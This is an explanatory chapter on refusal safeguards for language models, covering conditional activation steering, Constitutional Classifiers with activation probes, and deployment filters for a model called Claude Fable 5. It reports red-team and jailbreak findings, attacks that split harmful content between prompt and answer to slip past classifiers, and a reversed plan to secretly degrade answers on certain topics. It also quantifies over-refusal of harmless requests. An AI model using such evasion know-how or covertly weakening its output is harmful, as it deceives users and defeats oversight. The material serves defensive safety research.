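1. Tell the attacker. Repeat the test with someone who knows which layers are frozen or which repair will follow. Layer freezing and removal of the two largest components both ended at zero refusal under this test.
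2. Report a range. Vary the amount of harmful data and state where the defence fails. On Llama, a test with five harmful examples would have made freezing look reliable, and a test with 100 would have made it look useless.
3. Score harmless prompts too. One repair brought refusal of harmful requests back to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. Compare with an arbitrary change of the same size. Freeze as many layers somewhere else, or shrink the update by as much as the projection does. If the result is the same, the location isn't doing the work.
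5. Give the defender something to observe. The provider needs a sign that the repair has failed. A detector based on the shape of the weight update, set to flag about 5% of harmless fine-tunes, caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

The developer of the two-domain assistant should run these checks separately for biology and cyber. After Chhabra and colleagues' repair, the share of harmful in-domain requests that Llama-2 answered fell by 17 percentage points in medicine but only about 1 point in finance.

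## Switching refusal on by topic while the model runs

A developer can change a model's activations instead of its weights, and do so only when a prompt is on a restricted topic. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, the best-known way to do this. Steering every prompt toward refusal blocks harmless requests too, so CAST first checks the prompt's topic.

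### How conditional steering works

The developer starts with a behaviour vector, which pushes the model toward refusing. To build one, Lee, Padhi and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary requests, and combined each with 100 typical openings of refusals and 100 of compliant answers, giving 10,000 pairs. "Explain dark matter", for example, appears with "Sorry I can't" and with "Sure! Let me". They averaged the activations over each opening, centred them, and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the data vary most. Both halves of a pair share an instruction, so that direction should mostly reflect refusing versus complying.

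The condition vector represents the topic. To compute it, the developer contrasts prompts on the topic with other prompts, averages the activations over each whole prompt, and extracts the first principal component in the same way.

While the model runs, CAST updates the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\cdot \alpha \cdot v$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour vector, $\alpha$ its strength, and $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ the part of $h$ that lies along the condition vector $c$. The cosine similarity between $h$ and that part is high when most of $h$ lies along $c$. The function $f$ is a switch with threshold $\theta$:

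$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the cyber condition vector is (1, 0), the behaviour vector is (0, 2), $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.7. A request for ransomware gives the activation (4, 3), which has length 5. The part along the condition vector is (4, 0), so the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. That is above the threshold, so CAST adds 1.5 times (0, 2) and the activation becomes (4, 6). A request for a soup recipe gives (3, 4), with a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. That is below the threshold, so CAST adds nothing and the model answers as it would have without steering.

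In a real model, CAST usually checks the condition at one layer and adds the behaviour vector at several later ones. The similarity does not depend on whether $h$ points along $c$ or against it, and in some layers it is lower for prompts on the topic than for other prompts. In those layers, the developer steers when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it.

IBM's steering toolkit includes *CAST*, a demonstration by Lee, Padhi and colleagues that switches refusal on for legal questions in Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion weights. It scores each request at layer 7 and switches refusal on if the score is below 0.038. Four legal questions scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and the model declined or deflected them. Four other requests, such as one for a story about a dog, scored between 0.039 and 0.042, and the model answered them as before. The request for the dog story scored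 only 0.0014 above the threshold.

The legal questions were all harmless, such as how AI influences liability in malpractice cases. A condition vector built from a topic detects the topic whether or not a request is dangerous, so a biology condition built this way would make the two-domain assistant refuse biology homework questions. To avoid this, the developer would have to contrast dangerous biology with harmless biology, as refusal training does with look-alikes.

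### Refusal with and without the condition

In their main experiment, Lee, Padhi and colleagues built a condition for harm in general from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and the same number of ordinary Alpaca prompts. They then tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

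| Model | No steering | Behaviour vector always added | Added only if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
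| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |

On average, conditional steering raised refusal of harmful prompts from 44% to 84%, and refusal of harmless ones from 1.8% to 3.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained for safety, refused 76.2% of harmful prompts and 2.0% of harmless ones on the same test. Hermes refused 98.0% of harmful prompts when it was always steered and 83.3% when it was steered conditionally, so steering probably stayed off for about one harmful prompt in seven.

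The test was fairly easy, though. The harmless prompts were requests like naming two countries that use the euro, which are clearly different from harmful requests. The harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench, the benchmark that the machine-written training prompts imitated.

### Combining rules

A developer can use several conditions at once by changing the switch. For the two-domain assistant, it could be

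$$f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{bio} > \theta_{bio} \text{ or } s_{cyber} > \theta_{cyber} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each condition can have its own layer and threshold. A request to hack a DNA synthesiser would need to trigger only one of them.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues tested such rules with five topics: hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. They rewrote the same Alpaca prompts for each topic, so that the sets differed mainly in subject. Rules such as "if the topic is hate speech or legal opinions, refuse" increased refusals on the chosen topics. Subtracting the behaviour vector when a condition was met reduced refusals on that topic. Combining additions with subtractions weakened the added refusals, apparently because the conditions sometimes conflicted.

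Reversing the comparison gives the rule "if the topic is not X, refuse", which suits the bank's customer-service bot. This rule also worked on four kinds of request absent from the training data: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. It worked better when X was more distinct in meaning from other topics. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

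The two-domain assistant might do better if it refused only requests that are both about biology and harmful. This rule is easy to write into the switch, but the switch will miss a harmful biology request if either condition fails to detect it. If each condition detects 85% of the requests it should and their errors are independent, the switch will catch only about 72% of harmful biology requests.

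### Choosing the layer, threshold and examples

A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps whichever has the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 combines the share of target prompts detected with the share of detections that are correct. Lee, Padhi and colleagues found no range of thresholds that suits all models. Hermes needed values between 0 and 0.1, while Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness. They still chose the behaviour vector's strength and layers by hand.

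Adding more examples soon stops helping, perhaps because CAST can use only distinctions that the model already makes. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat, an advantage over retraining.

The F1 score can mislead a developer because half of the training prompts are harmful. If 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, as in the earlier spillover example, the average rates above mean about 400 more refusals of harmful requests and over 18,000 more refusals of harmless ones. A developer should therefore choose the threshold using a sample with a realistic share of harmful prompts, or at least give false alarms much more weight.

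### Where the switch fails

Independent tests have been less favourable. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran CAST on six models with the same five topics. The table covers crime planning and gives the share of crime requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Model | Crime refused without steering | Always steered | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 84.6% / 25.0% | 81.8% / 1.8% |
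| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 75.2% / 47.2% | 41.2% / 0.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4% | 65.4% / 48.6% | 65.4% / 48.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8% | 86.0% / 22.2% | 77.0% / 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.6% | 87.2% / 49.6% | 79.4% / 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.8% | 90.2% / 68.0% | 78.4% / 19.4% |

CAST worked very well on Llama-3.1-8B. On the 1B model, its results were identical to those of constant steering, so the switch was apparently on for every prompt. On the 3B model, the switch was mostly off, and the model refused only 9.8% of requests for sexual content. Kasliwal and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a single random seed, so their figures may somewhat understate CAST's performance. But *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a study of toxic text, also found that the switch often stayed off in a model with 2 billion weights and worked well in one with 7 billion.

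Switching refusal on by topic can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) started with 50 harmful requests that each of four models had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure and five harmless prompts with the same alarming words. CAST, again with a general harm condition, cut the share of these harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 97.1% to 70.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

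The switch can also wrongly trigger refusal on prompts that are clearly harmless. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran CAST's grid search on Llama-3.1 and found that many ordinary maths questions fell on the refusal side of the chosen threshold. The search had separated harmful from harmless prompts in its training data, but maths questions were unlike either.

Because the method averages activations over the prompt, it should be less reliable on prompts that mix topics. In the two-number example, if a tenth of a prompt's tokens have the ransomware activation and the rest have the recipe activation, the average is (3.1, 3.9), the similarity is 0.62, and refusal stays off. This is an inference from how the vectors are built, and the effect in a real model may be smaller because the activations of later tokens carry information about earlier ones.

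A clearer gap is that CAST can miss topics that emerge late, because it checks the condition only on the first pass over the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds the behaviour vector for every token of the answer; otherwise, nothing in that answer can switch refusal on. Checking again at each user turn would help, but a harmful goal may be spread across turns that each look harmless. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared simulated conversations of this kind with single requests for the same goal. All three assistants it tested gave much more harmful help in the conversations, though the comparison did not involve CAST.

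CAST also needs access to the model's activations, so a hospital that uses a model through a provider's interface can't install it. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave it out. Providers have to modify their serving software to use CAST, and it adds a little computation to every request.

Kasliwal and colleagues avoid that overhead by building refusal into the weights. They find the MLP weights that matter most for refusing a category, fine-tune only those weights in two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, and add the difference between the copies to the original. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model edited for crime refused 83.6% of crime requests and 2.6% of harmless ones, which is about as good as CAST. But without the switch, most of the confinement to a topic was lost. In a separate test, the same model refused every legal-advice prompt, up from 65% before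 the edit, and 90% of health prompts, up from 50%.

### Replacing the threshold

Several newer methods try to make the switch less brittle. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace it with a learned matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

They choose $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless training prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. Suppose the second number in $h$ is 0 for harmless prompts and 1 for malicious ones. A matrix that ignores the first number and multiplies the refusal direction by the second meets both goals. A prompt with 0.5 is steered half as strongly as a malicious one, whereas CAST would steer it either fully or not at all. Another method, AdaSteer, varies the steering strength according to a measure of harmfulness.

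Canesse and colleagues compared these methods with CAST. Each cell shows the share of harmful requests and their variants that were refused, followed by the share of similar harmless requests that were answered. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1% / 98.6% | 32.2% / 99.2% | 31.2% / 97.1% | 18.2% / 98.8% |
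| Always steered | 95.6% / 66.8% | 89.9% / 63.2% | 88.4% / 47.8% | 87.1% / 28.4% |
| CAST | 82.5% / 82.4% | 67.5% / 91.4% | 81.5% / 70.8% | 58.5% / 76.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 84.4% | 77.2% / 96.0% | 88.5% / 65.3% | 87.6% / 86.7% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 94.2% | 73.2% / 95.8% | 87.7% / 73.8% | 65.8% / 94.8% |

AlphaSteer beat CAST on both measures in all four models, but it lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points, compared with 0.1 to 3.4 for CAST. It protects harmless prompts only when their activations are like those it learned from, and exam questions may be too different.

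Kwon and colleagues' ALTSTEER averages the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction across all layers, and steers if the average is above zero. In their tests, this separated harmful prompts from maths questions better than CAST did. ALTSTEER steers the start of the answer toward refusal and later parts increasingly toward explanations and safe alternatives. *GAPS* (Fereidouni and Sajjad, 2026) switches steering on or off separately for each number in the activation. Combined with a method that scales the steering strength, it cut Gemma-3's rate of toxic text from 6.52% to 0.48%, while scaling alone cut it to 3.52%. Its experiments cover toxicity and the removal of concepts, but not refusal.

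These methods mostly don't let a developer choose which topics to refuse. ALTSTEER's signal depends on how far the model already leans toward refusing, whatever the subject, and AlphaSteer learns to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones in general. To confine AlphaSteer to biology and cyber, a developer could add dangerous requests on other subjects to the prompts that steering must leave alone. So far, the most direct evidence on whether topic rules work comes from CAST, and it is mixed.

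### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that changed the model's behaviour by topic while it ran. Anthropic described the safeguard in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Willison (2026) preserves the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. The possible methods were changing the prompt, applying steering vectors and making small LoRA-style weight updates. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

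The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard as changing the model's capabilities at run time, and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic did not say which of the three methods it used in practice. The safeguard was meant to make answers worse without telling the user. By contrast, CAST makes a model refuse, which the user can see, and Fable's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity openly handed requests to another model.

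Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, whose account of RLHF appears earlier, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

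Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Flagged requests now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or the API refuses them and gives a reason. Willison's follow-up, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff", and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new version.

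So secrecy had a benefit: fewer harmless requests would set off the safeguard. But users affected by mistake would have had no way to notice or appeal. Suppose the safeguard weakens 5% of a researcher's requests, and the model does badly on 10% of the rest without any interference. About a third of the bad answers then come from the safeguard, and the researcher can't tell which ones. Outside testers would have trouble too, because over-refusal rates don't count weakened answers.

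Understanding AI notes in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that Anthropic had disclosed the policy on page 13 of the system card. Critics found it there and forced a change, which is a good argument for publishing such documents. But the disclosure didn't help users looking at a particular answer, who need to be told when the safeguard acts. A switch like CAST's makes this technically easy, because $f$ is already either 0 or 1 for each request and the developer only has to show it.

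## Filtering and rerouting requests by domain outside the model

A developer can also leave the main model as it is and put a safety classifier around it. If the classifier scores a conversation too high, the serving software blocks the answer or hands the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Changing a biology filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the kind of spillover that retraining does, though the filter can still cause over-refusal.

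### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the assistant may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

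For the two-domain assistant, the developer might write a rule against helping to make pathogens more transmissible, with an exception for questions about vaccine storage. A language model then writes example conversations that each rule forbids and others that it allows, and the developer fine-tunes a small model to distinguish the two kinds. The exceptions serve the same purpose as look-alikes in refusal training.

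The developer also has to choose the score above which the filter acts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) mostly set this threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Red-teamers, people who try to defeat the safeguard, attack the filter before and after release. When they succeed, the developer can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the small model without changing the assistant.

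### The first version

The 2025 system used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. Both covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks worked 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak.

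The filter increased computation by 23.7% and made the assistant refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Neither classifier compared the prompt with the answer, so the filter could miss attacks, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each looked harmless by itself.

Such disguises usually make the model worse at its task. In the researchers' tests, Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. An attacker therefore loses some of the capability that made the model worth attacking. But the loss varied a lot between the two disguises, and the researchers expect that attackers could find others that reduce performance less.

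### Judging the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the answer, together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens. Unlike CAST, it can therefore catch a request that looks harmless until the model starts to answer it.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and screens every exchange, passing on only the roughly 10% of traffic that it flags. The average compute per exchange is then 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the larger classifier every time would take. Because a flag from the small classifier only sends the exchange to the larger one, it can flag too many exchanges without causing refusals. In the final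 system, a probe on the main model's activations does the screening with even less compute.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counts as useful if it is at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
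|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as weak as the first design, they would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Assuming independent discoveries, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

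How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the version of the first design that Cunningham and colleagues built for this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop didn't come from the new architecture. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got useful answers to all eight questions. That result covers only the people who took part. The paid red-teamers also found no universal jailbreak for the system with two ordinary classifiers, but experts outside the programme found one with a lot of effort and automated tools.

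### How the probe works

The probe reuses numbers that the main model computes anyway. For each token $t$, it joins the activations from every layer into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Training determines $W$ and $b$, and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A positive $z_t$ means a probability above one half. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, computing $p_t$ takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token.

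A single alarm stops the whole answer, so a probe that reacted to individual words would cause far too many refusals. In training, the researchers average $z_t$ over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −1, the average is about −0.4, which still counts as harmless.

The labels cause another problem. Each training exchange has only one label, so a harmful exchange counts as harmful from its first word, even if it opens with small talk. The researchers therefore give each position in the exchange a different weight in the loss:

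$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and the constant $\tau$ was 1, so a position with a score of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2. The penalty is almost zero when the probe treats the small talk as harmless, but heavy when it raises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which makes it a poor final judge for a biology filter. But the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores for every exchange that the probe escalates:

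$$z_{final} = 0.55\, z_{probe} + 0.45\, z_{classifier}$$

Suppose the filter blocks anything with a combined score above zero, and a question about bacterial toxins gets a probe score of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer goes through. If the classifier gives it 1, the combined score is 1.55 and the filter blocks it.

In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

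OpenAI built a two-stage biology filter in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first determines only whether the content is related to biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. A topic filter is easier to understand and check, and it fits the idea of confinement well. But it sends every biology homework question to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's probe screens for harm and should let most homework pass.

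### Most blocked requests are harmless

Harmful requests are so rare that even a very accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 5,000 harmless requests and at most 100 harmful ones, so at most about 2% of its blocks are correct. To make half of them correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.001%.

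(The measured 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, including any harmful exchanges, so the true false-alarm rate may be slightly lower. With harm this rare, it makes almost no difference.)

The second stage is needed because, by the same numbers, the assistant would block about 550,000 exchanges if it refused everything that the probe escalated.

The average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose 1% of the 10 million exchanges are about biology, and all the false alarms fall among them. Biology users then see 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 exchanges, a rate of 5%. A company that reports only the overall rate could fail to notice how often it blocks harmless biology exchanges.

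Looking at accounts instead of single exchanges helps somewhat. A typical user would set off the filter at most once in 1,000 harmless exchanges, so someone who sets it off 50 times while trying out jailbreaks stands out. But a virologist with a 5% false-alarm rate would also reach 50 over the same number of exchanges, so the provider can't tell the two apart by counting flags.

As with spillover, only severe harms justify so many mistakes, which is a reason to restrict strict filters to a few very dangerous domains. How much these mistakes inconvenience users also depends on what happens to a blocked request, since an answer from a slightly weaker model is much less annoying than a refusal.

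### Where Anthropic drew the line for Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 had separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in less than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters covered a much wider range of content.

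Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable fell back for most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and that the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and they beat specialised protein models without having been trained for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

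Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two more examples of dual use. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic published its rules in more detail, with four categories of request.

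| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
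| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Some benign requests closely resemble prohibited ones. Debugging is benign unless the code is malware, in which case it is prohibited. Modifying malware is also prohibited, but taking it apart is benign. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission, and the same attack without permission is a crime. The classifier can't tell from the text whether the user has permission, so Anthropic handles such cases through vetted access to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model.

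The boundary also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, and to allow it to find the rest. So the boundary has to move whenever a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable doesn't change.

### The safety margin and who pays for it

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap, so a threshold set at the intended boundary would let some harmful requests through. A lower threshold blocks more of the harmful requests but also many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable's margin for cybersecurity as much larger than in any earlier launch.

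A simple calculation shows why a developer might want a very wide margin. Let $C$ be the cost of blocking a harmless request and $H$ the harm avoided by blocking a harmful one. If $p$ is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times $C$, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If fallback makes a mistaken block only a fifth as bad as a refusal, the cutoff drops to about 1 in 50,000, so the developer should block more requests, including more harmless ones.

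This holds only if the fallback model can't do the dangerous work itself. Otherwise, rerouting avoids less harm, and $H$ shrinks too. Choosing the fallback model is therefore part of the safeguard. By August, Anthropic was sending Fable's flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which it judged less capable in biology.

The formula also leaves out the fact that $C$ and $H$ fall on different groups of people. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of a biological attack, but biologists and people with medical questions lose access to the best model. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold Fable back for weeks or months, so users in other fields got access earlier and Anthropic could start selling the model sooner.

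The safeguards also burdened business customers whose requests never set off a filter. Anthropic began to keep all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that work across many requests, which a classifier that scores one conversation would miss. After complaints, Anthropic developed a version of this monitoring that lets customers store the data themselves.

### What the red-teamers found

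Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty for the cybersecurity filter, and none found a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did better than the others. Anthropic reports that the institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak for long tasks in a brief initial testing window. This partial progress counts against the filter more than the bounty result counts in its favor, because a determined attacker would have much longer. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone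 uses them widely.

Amazon researchers found a narrower weakness soon after launch. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

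Anthropic argues that the bypass did little damage. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By its account, the Amazon researchers reached the safety margin but not the behaviours that the margin protects. This is a fair defence in this case, although it comes from the company whose product the government had just restricted.

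Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Repairs like this tend to widen the filter unless the developer also narrows it elsewhere.

Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds no capability has zero severity, whatever its other scores. For example, Anthropic rates a jailbreak that reveals the Log4Shell vulnerability as serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, and as harmless today, because every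 scanner can find it.

Filters can fail, so they need to be backed by other safeguards. Anthropic combines its classifiers with safety training, access controls and later analysis of logs. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of frontier developers' practices published in August 2026, treats monitoring and access control as deployment measures used alongside data filtering, safety training and tests before release.

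### Narrowing the biology filter

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier with newly generated data. Users could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

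Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The revision helped patients and students most, and helped researchers whose work is closest to dangerous topics much less.

In August, Anthropic gave 85% as the drop in biology fallbacks generally, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, gives the same figure for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Readers can't work out from either figure how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but it published no miss rate with the announcement. Without the miss rate, readers can't tell whether the classifier really improved, because a filter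 can also reduce its false alarms by 85% by letting more requests through.

### Later versions and the November pause

Fable 5.1 came with a narrower cybersecurity filter. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The drop reflects both a classifier that makes fewer mistakes and a looser policy. Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, but still rerouted requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

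Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the remaining filter hinders programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the same model with lighter safeguards scored 60.9%. Anthropic ran Fable with its filters on, and Opus 4.8 completed the tasks that triggered the cybersecurity filter. Some of the 5-point gap may be noise, but it suggests that a filter aimed at cyberattacks also affects ordinary programming, a kind of spillover that occurs without any change to the model's weights.

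Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the version released on 9 November. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his disclosure that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of what it believes more capable models require.

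Johnson treats this pause and a six-week delay as the same thing. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay of at least six weeks applies to training a new model. The release pause depends on the classifiers, and the quoted passage gives no end date for it.

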